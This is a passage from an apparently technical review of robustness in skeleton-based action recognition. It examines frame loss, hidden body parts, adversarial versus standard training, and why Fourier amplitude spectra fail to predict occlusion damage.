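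The harm from lost frames also depends on how they are arranged. *SHARDeg* (Malzard, Mital and colleagues, 2025) tested five skeleton models on a larger version of the same dataset, with 120 actions. It removed up to 90% of the frames at regular intervals, at random, or in a single block. The accuracy of DeGCN, the best model on clean data, fell from 87.2% to 55% with regular gaps, 42% with random gaps and 16% with a single block.

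Part of this pattern can be interpreted in terms of frequency. Keeping every tenth frame of a recording made at 30 frames per second leaves three per second, enough to follow movements of up to 1.5 cycles per second. Regular gaps therefore remove only fast movement, while a block removes all movement during it. Malzard and colleagues did not measure spectra. They suggest that a block is more likely to remove all the informative frames at once. Tanaka's test used only random gaps, so its success doesn't extend to long interruptions.

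Interpolation matters here too. When Malzard and colleagues filled the gaps by linear interpolation, the MS-G3D model gained more than 40 points at 80% loss. Three models that already resample their input to a fixed length gained only 0.8 points on average. Interpolation may therefore explain much of the high scores in the frame-loss test of Tanaka and colleagues, however they trained the networks. Interpolation helped little with blocks, where the best of the five models reached only 23.9% at 90% loss on the main split of the data.

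### Later work on skeletons and point clouds

Later researchers have used the Fourier heat map on skeletons mostly to check new methods. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Skeleton Recognition with Fourier Analysis* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models that must adapt to new settings and unfamiliar actions.

More work has gone into point clouds, sets of points on the surface of an object. To define frequencies for them, researchers link each point to its nearest neighbours and use the Laplacian of the resulting graph. *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain* (2022) measured 12,311 point clouds and found almost 75% of their energy in the lowest 100 of 1,024 frequencies. Several defences build on this concentration. *LPF-Defense* (2022) trains classifiers on smoothed shapes to keep them from relying on fine detail, where it finds most of the adversarial changes. *Certified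 L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) classifies several low-frequency samples of the same cloud and combines the predictions by voting, which guarantees robustness to changes up to a given size. *PWAVEP* (2026) also uses the graph spectrum, but to clean suspect clouds before classification.

A skeleton's graph is fixed by anatomy, so its frequencies stay the same when the joints move. In this respect skeletons are more convenient to analyze than point clouds, where the graph depends on the points' positions and moving or deleting points can change the frequencies.

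*Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning* (2026) comes closest to the sensitivity measurements on skeletons. It applies the graph Fourier transform to the gradients of models that receive point clouds. With plain coordinates, the models responded mainly to low graph frequencies. Adding sines and cosines of the coordinates to the input raised the response to high frequencies, even in an untrained network. A network's frequency sensitivity therefore depends partly on how its input is encoded, which is another reason not to attribute the absence of the trade-off to architecture alone.

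Designers of skeleton models have mostly used frequencies to improve accuracy on clean data, and they tend to strengthen the high frequencies, which carry fast motion. *Frequency Guidance Matters* (2024) amplifies them because subtle movements appear there with little energy. *Frequency-Enhanced Diffusion Models* (2026), whose model recognises actions it has no training examples for, restores high-frequency motion that an earlier model had suppressed. Neither result is evidence about robustness, although a model that responds more to fast changes might suffer more from noise.

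*Spectral Scalpel* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that labels every frame of a long skeleton recording. Its filters learn which temporal frequencies to strengthen or weaken, and an extra loss pushes the amplitude spectra of neighbouring actions apart. Its largest gains over a similar model, LaSA, were on short actions with abrupt starts and stops, such as bowing, and it also did better on fast, repetitive ones such as typing. But it did worse on taking off a hat, by 10.7% on one split of the data. Taking off a hat is roughly the reverse of putting one on, and reversing a movement leaves its amplitudes unchanged, so the extra loss can't help to separate the two.

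Ji and colleagues also tested the trained models on damaged skeletons. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy when they added Gaussian noise at half the scale of the data, and when they hid a random 30% of the joints.

| | Noise | Hidden joints |
|---|---|---|
| DeST | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| LaSA | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Spectral Scalpel | 2.0% | 3.6% |

The loss under noise was about four fifths smaller than LaSA's, but the loss from hidden joints was only about one fifth smaller. Ji and colleagues credit both improvements to the removal of irrelevant high frequencies. That is plausible for noise, although they did not test their own network without the filters. For hidden joints, there is little improvement to explain. The hidden joints were also scattered at random over the body, so a network could often make up for a missing one from its neighbours, which is impossible when a whole arm is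 missing.

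## Hidden body parts: where the frequency prediction failed

When Tanaka and colleagues hid whole body parts, their heat maps led to the wrong prediction. They used a test that Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020) devised for *Richly Activated Graph Convolutional Network for Robust Skeleton-based Action Recognition*. The test sets the coordinates of the left arm, right arm, both hands, both legs or torso to zero. Neither standard nor adversarial training had included skeletons with missing parts.

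Tanaka and colleagues expected adversarial training to help against any common corruption, whatever its spectrum, because it had helped against both slow and fast noise. They also measured the spectrum of each occlusion and found, for example, that hiding the left arm changes high spatial frequencies in the bone-motion feature. Adversarial training had made the networks less sensitive to those frequencies. But with the left arm hidden, the adversarially trained ST-GCN scored 73.6%, while the standard one scored 84.4%.

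The table gives all the ST-GCN scores as percentages, with standard training first and adversarial training second. As before, the scores cover only sequences that both versions classified correctly when nothing was hidden.

| | Left arm | Right arm | Both hands | Both legs | Torso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 86.7 / 78.3 | 72.8 / 61.3 | 80.5 / 48.5 | 95.5 / 87.5 | 69.3 / 63.6 |
| Joint motion | 83.2 / 75.0 | 67.2 / 57.6 | 95.8 / 62.0 | 92.0 / 88.2 | 74.1 / 89.4 |
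| Bone | 82.0 / 65.0 | 63.8 / 52.0 | 49.4 / 62.6 | 59.7 / 75.0 | 46.9 / 54.7 |
| Bone motion | 84.4 / 73.6 | 67.9 / 56.8 | 85.7 / 71.1 | 88.9 / 87.0 | 73.3 / 83.8 |

Tanaka and colleagues use bone motion as their example, but the results on joint positions contradict the frequency account more clearly. On bone motion, they had already found that the standard TCA-GCN was more robust in one region of the spectrum. On joint positions, the heat maps had shown the adversarially trained networks to be more robust across the whole spectrum, so they should have handled occlusion better whichever frequencies it disturbed. Instead, the standard networks did better in all ten comparisons, five for each architecture.

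### The result depends on the part and the feature

Two networks, four features and five parts make 40 comparisons, and standard training does better in 30 of them. The next table breaks these down by part. The counts and averages are computed from the published scores, and a negative lead means that adversarial training did better.

| Hidden part | Wins for standard training | Average lead of standard training | Range |
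|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm | 8 of 8 | 11.2 points | 8.2 to 17.0 |
| Right arm | 8 of 8 | 12.5 points | 9.6 to 16.3 |
| Both hands | 6 of 8 | 14.9 points | −13.2 to 33.8 |
| Both legs | 5 of 8 | 1.9 points | −15.3 to 17.6 |
| Torso | 3 of 8 | −4.3 points | −15.3 to 5.7 |

So the prediction failed every time for the arms, but was right more often than not for the torso. Standard training did better in all 10 comparisons on joint positions, 8 of 10 on bone motion, 7 of 10 on joint motion and 5 of 10 on bones. The claim that the frequency account fails for occlusion is therefore fair for the arms and for joint positions, but too strong for the rest. The 40 comparisons are also not independent, because they come from only 16 trained networks, each tested five times.

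In all 16 networks, hiding the right arm lowered scores by 12 to 19 points more than hiding the left (again computed from the scores). Song and colleagues tested seven models on both the 60-action and the 120-action version of the dataset, and their results show the same pattern in all 14 cases, with a difference of 9 to 17 points. This is probably because most people eat, throw and shake hands with the right hand, but neither group compared left-handed with right-handed performances. Song and colleagues report that their models could not recognise some actions, such as handshaking, without the right arm.

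A spectrum isn't well suited to explaining this difference. The two arms are mirror images on the skeleton graph, so the same displacement of either arm has the same spatial amplitudes. Their spectra can differ only because people hold and move the two arms differently.

### The missing-signal explanation

Tanaka and colleagues suggest that hiding a part removes features the network needs to recognise the action. They conclude that Fourier analysis can't explain this and that other approaches are needed.

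The missing data explains why occlusion hurts performance, but not why it hurts performance more after adversarial training, since hiding an arm removes the same data from both versions of a network. The adversarially trained version must have relied more on the arm or been worse at processing what replaced it, and the study measured neither.

Lost frames are also missing signal, and the adversarially trained networks usually did better on them. But interpolation fills lost frames with plausible values, while hidden body parts are set to zero. A fairer comparison would test both methods on both kinds of gap, by setting some lost frames to zero and estimating the positions of some hidden arms. If the adversarially trained networks did worse wherever gaps were filled with zeros, the cause would be the filling, but if they did worse on hidden arms with either method, the cause would be the loss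 of the arm.

### Zero may be a misleading value

A joint set to zero still has a position. In a depth camera's coordinates, zero is the camera's location, so a hidden arm ends up metres in front of the person. Some preprocessing first subtracts the position of the spine, so the arm ends up in the middle of the body instead. Either way, nothing in the input marks the arm as missing, and the network processes the false position like any other.

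Song and colleagues' results suggest that zeros can do far more harm than the loss of information. On the 120-action dataset, they set each joint to zero with a probability of 0.2. ST-GCN's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 4.1%, although hiding the whole right arm had only lowered it to 47.3%. Their own one-stream network is built on ST-GCN but also receives movements and positions relative to the spine. It fell only from 80.0% to 75.1% under the same random deletion. The remaining joints therefore still held enough information to recognise most actions, and ST-GCN failed to use it. Song and colleagues attribute the collapse to the broken graph structure. (On the 60-action dataset, the one-stream network's scores under random deletion are identical to its scores in a noise test, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.)

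Networks can also be confidently wrong about such skeletons. In *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2026), accuracy fell as the number of zero-valued joints per frame rose from one to five, but the model's confidence stayed above 90%. The same happened with random jitter, so the overconfidence isn't specific to zeros.

Whether zeros explain the *reversal* between standard and adversarial training is a separate question, and Tanaka and colleagues' own scores give some evidence on it. In a motion feature, zero just means that the part isn't moving, which is quite normal for a hand. In the bone feature, zero is impossible, because it means a bone without length. (If the software computes bones after the deletion, the result is no better, since a bone then stretches from a visible joint to the zero point. Song and colleagues set all differences that involve a hidden joint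 to zero. Tanaka and colleagues don't describe this step.)

With both hands hidden, the standard networks scored 84% to 96% on motion features but only 34% to 49% on bones, as expected if impossible values do harm. On bones, the adversarially trained networks did better than the standard ones, as predicted from the heat maps. For the hands, the prediction failed worst on the motion features, where zero is an ordinary value and the standard networks led by 15 to 34 points. Misleading zeros probably account for some of the damage, but they are a poor explanation of why adversarial training made things worse.

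The pattern isn't consistent, though. With the left arm hidden, the standard networks scored between 82% and 87% on every feature, including bones. It is unclear why giving two hands zero length should lower the scores so much more than giving a whole arm zero length.

To settle the matter, one could hide the same parts again and change only the replacement. Besides zero, the hidden joints could take their average position in the training data, or stay where they were in the first frame. A more thorough version would tell the network which joints are missing. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Skeleton Visibility for Action Recognition*, describe a network that does this for people who are partly outside the camera's view. Its attention layers combine information from different joints, and each joint's weight depends on a score $s_j$. The network adds the logarithm of the joint's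 visibility $v_j$, which is 1 for a visible joint and 0 for an invisible one, plus a tiny constant $\varepsilon$:

$$e^{\,s_j+\log(v_j+\varepsilon)}=(v_j+\varepsilon)\,e^{\,s_j}$$

A visible joint keeps its weight, and an invisible one gets almost none, whatever its coordinates are. One could train such a network on complete skeletons, with and without adversarial training, and then hide an arm twice, marking it as visible once and as invisible once. Both tests remove the same information. If the standard version's lead disappeared when the arm was marked as invisible, the false position would have caused that lead. Dai and colleagues' network would need a slight change for this test, because a quarter of its channels go through an ordinary graph layer without the visibility term.

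### The change may be too large for the heat maps

The heat maps describe only small changes, made with waves between 0.5 and 3 in length, where length means the square root of the summed squares over all joints and frames. Suppose that an arm has four joints and that one of their coordinates is 0.5 metres from zero in all 64 frames. Setting it to zero is a change of length

$$0.5\times\sqrt{4\times64}=8$$

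If the origin is at the camera and the person stands three metres away, the length of the change in the depth coordinate is 48. The strongest Gaussian noise has a length of about 2 per coordinate before interpolation. The successful noise test was therefore within the range of the heat maps, while hiding a part probably wasn't, at least for joint positions. One network may well tolerate small displacements better than another but large ones worse, especially if it was trained on small attacks.

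There are two reasons to doubt that size is the whole explanation. First, the adversarially trained ST-GCN still did better under filtered noise far stronger than the heat-map waves, up to 355 on joint positions. Second, the standard networks also did better in every arm comparison on motion features, where deleting a part is a much smaller change. If an arm moves by 0.02 metres per frame along one coordinate, replacing that movement with zero makes a change of length only about 0.3, less than the weakest heat-map wave.

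A simple experiment could separate size from the other causes. Instead of setting the hidden joints $x$ to zero at once, one could shrink their coordinates gradually:

$$x\to(1-\alpha)\,x$$

The part is unchanged at $\alpha=0$ and gone at $\alpha=1$. The change to the input is $-\alpha x$, so $\alpha$ affects the strength of its spectrum but not the shape. When $\alpha$ is small, the change stays within the range the heat maps cover. If adversarial training helped there and hurt only as $\alpha$ approached 1, the heat maps would be correct but applied outside their range. If standard training already did better at small $\alpha$, the frequency account would have failed even within that range.

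The same experiment tests the missing-signal explanation. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, the data still contain the arm's whole movement at a smaller scale. If accuracy dropped steadily from the start, that would suggest that the distortion disrupts networks well before any information is lost.

### The two kinds of network may rely on different joints

A network that recognises throwing from the arm alone fails when the arm is hidden, but one that also uses the swaying of the body may still succeed. Song, Zhang and Wang (2019) observed in *Richly Activated Graph Convolutional Network for Action Recognition with Incomplete Skeletons*, an earlier version of their work, that a few main joints are enough to recognise most actions. Ordinary training therefore does little to make a network use the others. Adversarial training might narrow the choice further, to the joints whose movements a small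 attack can't disguise. That would favour the hands, which usually move the furthest.

The scores on the motion features fit this idea, and they are the best ones to look at because a zero in a motion feature is least likely to mislead the network. The table gives these scores with the hands hidden and with the torso hidden.

| | Standard, hands | Standard, torso | Adversarial, hands | Adversarial, torso |
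|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN, joint motion | 95.8% | 74.1% | 62.0% | 89.4% |
| TCA-GCN, joint motion | 84.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% | 93.2% |
| ST-GCN, bone motion | 85.7% | 73.3% | 71.1% | 83.8% |
| TCA-GCN, bone motion | 85.8% | 83.6% | 58.3% | 81.7% |

In all four cases, the standard network lost more when the torso was hidden, though only slightly in TCA-GCN, and the adversarially trained network lost much more when the hands were hidden. Adversarial training seems to have shifted the networks' reliance from the torso to the hands. This would explain why the frequency prediction failed for the hands but often held for the torso. Neither the size of the change nor the artificial zeros easily explain that difference. The shift is an inference from eight networks about which joints matter, and it is still unknown whether adversarial training also reduces the number of joints a network relies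 on.

Song and colleagues provide a way to count them. For the correct class $c$, they give every joint $i$ in every frame $t$ a score

$$\mathrm{score}_c(t,i)=\sum_k w^c_k\,f_k(t,i)$$

where $f_k$ is the $k$-th output of the last graph layer and $w^c_k$ is its weight in the decision for that class. A joint counts as activated if its score exceeds a set share of the highest score, and 30% worked best in their tests. One could compare the number and position of activated joints in the standard and adversarially trained networks. The map is only a rough guide, however, because by the last of ten layers each joint's values also contain information from its neighbours.

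Deleting joints would be a more decisive test. One could rank the joints by how much accuracy each network loses without them, then remove them in that order, using a neutral replacement for each. If the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell below 50% after fewer deletions, that would mean it relies on fewer joints. One could then hide groups of joints that matter equally to both networks. If the standard network's lead vanished, differences in reliance would be enough to explain the reversal. The reversal would need another cause if the lead persisted.

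There is some evidence that relying on more joints helps. Song and colleagues' full method trains several networks in sequence, each on the joints that the earlier ones didn't activate. With three networks instead of one, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.4% on skeletons without the right arm and from 66.8% to 74.2% on skeletons without the hands, but by only 1.5 points on complete skeletons. Part of the improvement may come simply from combining several networks.

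### Limits of the experiment

The scoring may slightly favour standard training. Keeping only the sequences that both versions get right removes more of the standard network's correct answers than the other's. Many of those removed were probably difficult sequences that the standard network would have got wrong first under occlusion. But if this were the main cause of the standard network's lead, the lead should be largest where the gap in clean accuracy is largest. ST-GCN on joint motion has the widest gap, 11.7 points, but the smallest lead with the left arm hidden, 8.2 points.

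All the comparisons use one dataset, one division into training and test subjects, and two graph networks. The adversarial networks all come from a single training recipe, with one attack method and one limit on the attack's size, and another recipe might change the result. *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition* (Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto, 2021) trained networks against attacks that change only the lengths of the bones, which leaves the attacker about 30 numbers to adjust. This training raised accuracy on clean data, whereas the recipe in the occlusion study lowered it. Changing a bone's length also displaces joints in the same way throughout a sequence, which is closer to occlusion than small independent shifts are. Networks trained this way would be an obvious choice to test next.

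The later study's results for standard training on joint positions agree well with Song and colleagues' earlier work. If we divide the earlier ST-GCN scores by the model's accuracy on complete skeletons, the model kept 88% of that accuracy without the left arm (87% in the later study), 75% without the right arm (73%), 78% without the hands (81%), 96% without the legs (96%) and 62% without the torso (69%).

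The comparison with adversarial training has no such support. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a rebuttal. Malzard and colleagues complained in 2025 that researchers had tested the robustness of skeleton models only shallowly and inconsistently. Researchers who later studied occlusion have mostly tried to build better networks, as Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) did in *Parts-Mamba*. The low loss that Ji and colleagues reported with 30% of the joints hidden doesn't contradict the result, because they hid scattered joints instead of whole parts and didn't compare standard with adversarial training.

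## What a spectrum leaves out when part of the input is missing

To predict the harm from a hidden arm, Tanaka and colleagues compared the amplitude spectrum of the change with a chart of the network's sensitivity. Neither includes phase, so neither shows where the change is. Location hardly matters for noise spread over the whole input, but it can determine how much harm a missing part does. The theorems used below are standard. The numerical examples, the condition for a valid prediction and the argument about mirror-image nodes are original derivations from them.

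### Occlusion as a mask

Take a signal $x$ of $N$ numbers and a mask $h$ that is 1 at the hidden positions and 0 elsewhere. Setting the hidden values to zero changes the signal by $d_n=-h_nx_n$. Multiplying two signals position by position convolves their transforms and divides the result by $N$, as Smith (2007), in *Dual of the Convolution Theorem*, sets out. With capitals for the transforms, the spectrum of the change is therefore

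$$D_k=-\frac1N\sum_j H_j\,X_{k-j}$$

where the indices wrap around. Every frequency in the signal contributes a copy of the mask's spectrum centred on that frequency, and the copies add up. For example, hiding the first number in 6, 2, 2, 2 gives a mask with $H_j=1$ at every frequency, so each $D_k$ is $-(12+4+4+4)/4=-6$. The direct calculation agrees, because the change is (−6, 0, 0, 0).

A connected block of $M$ hidden positions has the amplitudes

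$$|H_k|=\left|\frac{\sin(\pi kM/N)}{\sin(\pi k/N)}\right|$$

which is the formula in DSPRelated's *Rectangular Window Summary*, evaluated at the $N$ frequencies of the discrete transform. For a block of width 8 in a signal of length 32, the energy is distributed as follows:

| Frequency index | Share of energy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% |
| 1 and −1 | 40.7% |
| 2 and −2 | 20.5% |
| 3 and −3 | 4.6% |
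| All others | 9.2% |

If the hidden values are all equal, the change has exactly this spectrum. About 91% of its energy is in the seven lowest of the 32 frequencies, and the rest forms a long tail that reaches almost to the highest one. The tail comes from the block's sharp edges. According to DSPRelated's *Spectrum Analysis Windows*, the tail's amplitude halves with each doubling of frequency when the edges are abrupt, but falls to about an eighth for a mask shaped like a smooth hump. An out-of-focus lamp post should therefore disturb the high frequencies less than a pasted black square.

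Occlusion isn't always a low-frequency corruption, because its spectrum also depends on what the block hides. If the signal is the fastest wave, 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the same block produces a change centred on the highest frequency, with 91% of the energy within three steps of it. The arrangement of the hidden positions matters too. If eight positions of a constant signal are hidden at random, the seven lowest frequencies hold only about 40% of the energy on average. If every fourth position is hidden, they hold 25%, all of it at frequency zero. So we can't determine the spectrum from the fraction of the input hidden without also knowing the pattern and the content.

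### Moving the damage changes only the phase

Suppose the same change occurs $\Delta$ places further along. Its transform becomes

$$D_k\,e^{-2\pi ik\Delta/N}$$

which is the shift theorem, proved by Smith, in *Shift Theorem*. The added factor has size 1, so all amplitudes stay the same and only the phases change. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, use this fact to argue that phase mostly reflects the location of events such as lines and points.

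The theorem applies when the same change moves to a different place. When an occluder such as a lamp post moves, it hides different things, so its effect on the amplitudes may also change. But if two hidden places contain the same values, we can't tell from the amplitudes which one is missing.

*Fourier Phase Retrieval* (2017) lists three operations that never change a signal's Fourier amplitudes: shifting it, multiplying it by a constant phase factor, and reversing it and taking the complex conjugate (which leaves real numbers unchanged). A one-dimensional signal can also share its amplitudes with signals that these operations don't produce. *The geometry of ambiguity in one-dimensional phase retrieval* (2018) gives an upper limit of 64 candidates for a signal of eight numbers, counting signals related by the three operations as one. In two dimensions, the amplitudes determine almost every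 signal up to these three operations.

The two-dimensional result needs amplitudes at frequencies between the usual ones, which means surrounding the picture with blank space before transforming it. The change made by a small occluder already has blank space around it, since it is zero outside the patch. If the patch is at most half as wide and half as tall as the picture, the amplitude spectrum of the change therefore almost always determines the hidden content. It leaves open where the patch was, whether it was turned by 180 degrees, and whether the change made it brighter or darker. However, robustness researchers average the amplitudes over many pictures, which removes most of the detail about content.

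### Two spikes, one of which matters

The smallest example has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and two equal spikes:

$$x=(0,0,1,0,0,0,1,0)$$

A classifier reads only position 2 and answers "yes" if the value there is above ½. Deleting the spike at position 2 changes the answer, while deleting the spike at position 6 does nothing. The two changes have the transforms

$$D_k=-(-i)^k\quad\text{and}\quad D_k=-i^{\,k}$$

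so both have amplitude 1 at all eight frequencies. They agree at even frequencies and have opposite signs at odd ones. The damaged signals also have identical amplitudes, since each contains a single spike, so it wouldn't help to analyse the damaged input instead of the change.

This contradicts the testable version of the frequency account, in which two corruptions with the same amplitude spectrum should do about the same harm to a given network. Skeleton networks receive the right hand at the same node every time, and many actions in their training data depend on it, so a classifier that reads a single position is not as unrealistic as it may seem.

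The example resembles the actual skeleton result more closely if the spike at position 6 is twice as high and a second classifier reads only that position, answering "yes" if the value is above 1. A unit-size wave of strength 1.5 changes any value by at most 0.75, so it can never fool the second classifier. At every frequency, it can fool the first if a peak or trough falls on position 2. A heat map made at this strength would show the second classifier to be at least as robust as the first at every frequency. But deleting the spike at position 6 makes the second classifier fail and doesn't affect the first.

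So a network can do better across the whole heat map and still lose more accuracy when a part of the input is missing, if it depends on that part. The adversarially trained skeleton networks may depend on the hands in this way, but the example shows only that this is possible.

### When a spectral prediction is valid

The frequency account works in some cases, so there should be a condition that separates those from the two spikes. Assume that the network's score responds linearly to the change, with weight $g_n$ at position $n$. The effect on the score is $e=\sum_n g_nd_n$. By the power theorem, listed in CCRMA's *Fourier Theorems*, we can write the same number in terms of frequencies:

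$$e=\frac1N\sum_k \overline{G_k}\,D_k$$

The bar stands for the complex conjugate. Squaring and averaging over many random changes gives

$$\mathbb E[e^2]=\frac1{N^2}\sum_k\sum_l \overline{G_k}\,G_l\;\mathbb E\big[D_k\overline{D_l}\big]$$

The terms with $k=l$ contain only amplitudes. The terms with $k\neq l$ depend on how the phases of different frequencies are related. If the frequency components of the change are uncorrelated, these cross terms are zero and we are left with

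$$\mathbb E[e^2]=\frac1{N^2}\sum_k|G_k|^2\,\mathbb E|D_k|^2$$

This has the same form as the simple version of the frequency account, and under that condition it holds for any linear response.

Stationary noise, whose statistics are the same at every position, meets the condition when the signal is treated as a loop. Its phases are random and contain no information, so Smith (2011), in *Spectral Characteristics of Noise*, discards them and uses only the squared amplitudes. A deleted spike does not meet the condition. Smith (2011), in *Why an Impulse is Not White Noise*, points out that a single spike contains all frequencies in equal amounts, as white noise does, but isn't stationary, because it occurs at one particular position.

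For one fixed change, the formula gives the mean squared effect over all $N$ positions of the change, because the cross terms average to zero when the change is shifted by a random distance. For the two equal spikes it gives $8/64=1/8$. This is the correct average, since subtracting 1 at a random position has an effect of 1 in one case out of eight and 0 in the others. But the formula is wrong for each of the two deletions, whose true values are 1 and 0.

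The possible error grows with the number of frequencies in the change. By the triangle inequality, the squared effect is at most

$$\frac1{N^2}\Big(\sum_k|G_k||D_k|\Big)^2$$

For a single real wave of middle frequency, this is at most twice the spectral prediction. When both spectra are flat, it is $N$ times the prediction, where $N$ is 8 for the short signal and about 50,000 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Heat maps use single waves, for which phase matters least. Occlusion is close to the opposite extreme. As *Wavelet Methods for Studying the Onset of Strong Plasma Turbulence* (2018) explains, a localised structure needs coordinated contributions from nearly all frequencies.

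A randomly placed occluder comes closer to meeting the condition, but it still deletes the picture's own values. If a mask hides a random quarter of all positions, a linear network loses a quarter of its score on average, whereas noise with an average of zero doesn't lower the score on average. As with reduced contrast, the change is also related to the picture, and the formula leaves out that relationship. The fog-noise test had the same gap because it matched the strength of each frequency but left the components independent. In part occlusion, the occluder's position isn't random.

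A smaller mismatch is that the formula uses the average *squared* amplitude, but the charts published by Yin and colleagues and by Tanaka and colleagues show the average amplitude. Suppose hiding a part produces an amplitude of 10 in one recording out of ten and 0 in the others. The average amplitude is 1, and so is its square, but the average squared amplitude is 10. For Gaussian noise, the average squared amplitude and the square of the average differ by the same factor at nearly every frequency, so the chart still has the right shape. For occlusion the shape may be wrong, because the size of the change depends on what was hidden.

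Even a correct average effect doesn't determine the error rate. In the two-spike example, Gaussian noise with the same flat spectrum has a standard deviation of 0.35 at each position. It makes the classifier answer "no" in about 8% of cases, compared with 12.5% for subtracting 1 at a random position. If the threshold were 0.1 instead of ½, the noise would cause errors in about 0.5% of cases, and the subtraction still in 12.5%. The mean squared effect is 1/8 in all four cases, but the noise has many small effects, which a large enough margin prevents from changing the answer, while the subtraction usually has no effect and occasionally a large one.

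### Noise leaves evidence that deletion may remove

So far the classifiers have been fixed. But an explanation based on sensitivity suggests that a less sensitive network would solve the problem, which raises the harder question of how well the best possible classifier could do.

Suppose a signal of length 32 is zero except for a block of eight values, which are all 1 for one class and all −1 for the other. Setting the block to zero leaves 32 zeros for either class, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and the error rate is 50%.

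If the block instead stays in place and the input receives Gaussian noise with the same average energy at every frequency as the deletion, the average of the eight values has the wrong sign only about 0.7% of the time. A classifier that weights each frequency by its reliability has an error rate of about three in ten million. The block has energy at 25 of the 32 frequencies, and at each of these the signal is as strong as the noise. Evidence from independent frequencies adds up, so the mean of each class lies $\sqrt{25}=5$ standard deviations from the boundary.

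The comparison is idealised, since a trained network doesn't have the exact noise spectrum. But it shows that two changes with the same spectrum can differ in how much information they destroy, not just in how much they disturb a given network. A network can be trained to average out noise, but not to recover information that is no longer in the input.

The rest of the input may contain the same information as the hidden block. If a second block also indicated the class, hiding the first would not harm a classifier that used both. The spectrum of the change is the same with or without the second block, because it doesn't depend on anything outside the hidden block.

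### Mirror-image nodes on a graph

Graphs complicate the argument because a signal usually cannot be shifted along a graph, and because graph amplitudes contain some information about position.

This information doesn't remove the problem. Let a classifier read only the first node of the three-node path. The table shows the squared effect of subtracting 1 at each node, next to the spectral prediction $\sum_k|G_k|^2|D_k|^2$. (The graph transform preserves length, so there is no division by $N^2$.)

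| Node | True squared effect | Spectral prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.39 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.22 |
| Last | 0 | 0.39 |

The predicted value differs between the middle and the ends, but it is the same for the first node, where the change is harmful, and the last node, where the change is harmless.

The two ends have the same amplitudes because the path is symmetric, and the argument applies to any graph with a mirror symmetry. Let $P$ be the matrix that swaps every node with its mirror image. The swap leaves the edges as they were, so $PL=LP$ for the graph Laplacian $L$. For an eigenvector $u_k$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$,

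$$L(Pu_k)=P(Lu_k)=\lambda_k\,(Pu_k)$$

The mirrored eigenvector therefore has the same eigenvalue. If all eigenvalues are distinct, only one direction belongs to each, so $Pu_k$ must be $u_k$ or $-u_k$. It follows that a change $d$ and its mirror image $Pd$ have coefficients that differ at most in sign:

$$u_k^\top Pd=\pm\,u_k^\top d$$

Their amplitudes are identical at every graph frequency. Their joint Fourier amplitudes are identical too, because the transform over time comes afterwards and a change of sign doesn't affect its amplitudes.

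When eigenvalues repeat, the individual amplitudes may differ between nodes, but only because of an arbitrary choice of eigenvectors. A triangle has the eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3. One possible pair of eigenvectors for the repeated value is (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6. With this pair, a value of 1 at the first node has energies of 1/2 and 1/6, while a value of 1 at the third node has energies of 0 and 2/3. Another pair would give other energies, but the total for the repeated eigenvalue is 2/3 at every node. The part of the spectrum that doesn't depend on the choice of eigenvectors is therefore the same whichever node has the value.

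The left and right arms of a skeleton are mirror images, so spectra can't explain why hiding the right arm did more harm than hiding the left, except through differences in how people move their arms. A spectral prediction also doesn't account for which arm the network uses.

### Does adding phase repair the account?

Amplitudes omit the location of the change, but including the phases restores it. Amplitudes and phases together determine the change completely, so for a linear network the power theorem gives its exact effect. The two spikes then have the correct effects, −1 and 0.

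But the calculation is now a longer way to get $\sum_n g_nd_n$, which we could have computed directly from the positions. The frequency account was attractive because it reduced a corruption to a simple profile, such as "mostly low frequencies". That simplicity is lost if the description must include thousands of phases that matter in combination. The phases are also hard to summarise over many pictures, since coefficients with unrelated phases average towards zero.

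People depend on phase in speech as well as in pictures. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979), in *Phase in Speech and Pictures*, set every amplitude in the transform of a spoken sentence to 1 and kept the phases. The result sounded noisy but was fully intelligible, while a version with only the amplitudes was not. They also found exceptions, such as a sentence joined to its own reversal with a strong enough pulse in between. All the phases of this signal are zero, so keeping only the phases leaves a single click.

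Networks seem to depend less on phase. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) trained convolutional networks on different combinations of amplitude and phase and concluded that, without special measures, such networks rely more on amplitude. *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (2022) describes a picture that combines the phases of a revolver image with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle image, and infers from such cases that amplitude generally determines a convolutional network's answer.

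The gap between models and humans is narrowing. In *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024) exchanged phases between pictures in a set of 5,000 and tested over 150 models. More accurate models used phase more, and transformers tended to use it more than convolutional networks, but even the best model reached only about half of human performance. Part of the shortfall may be because pictures with exchanged phases are unlike anything in ordinary training data.

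It is tempting to conclude that amplitude spectra are good enough for networks, if not for people. That doesn't follow, even for a network that uses nothing but amplitudes. Adding a change to a signal gives

$$|X_k+D_k|^2=|X_k|^2+|D_k|^2+2|X_k||D_k|\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two coefficients. If both have amplitude 1, the result can be anything from 0 to 2. The network's input depends on whether the change strengthens or cancels the wave that was already there, and the amplitude of the change alone doesn't say which. Frequency grafting pointed the same way, since the fine detail of a misclassified picture hardly ever produced the same error in another picture.

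Garity and colleagues measure frequency reliance by mapping the pixels that matter to a model and taking the energy spectrum of that map. This spectrum omits location, just as the spectrum of a gradient does.

### Wavelets and other local transforms

A more promising remedy is to use wavelets, which keep a rough location alongside a rough frequency. Each wavelet is a short wave at one place, and longer wavelets capture slower variations. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, compares the first half of a stretch of the input with the second half.

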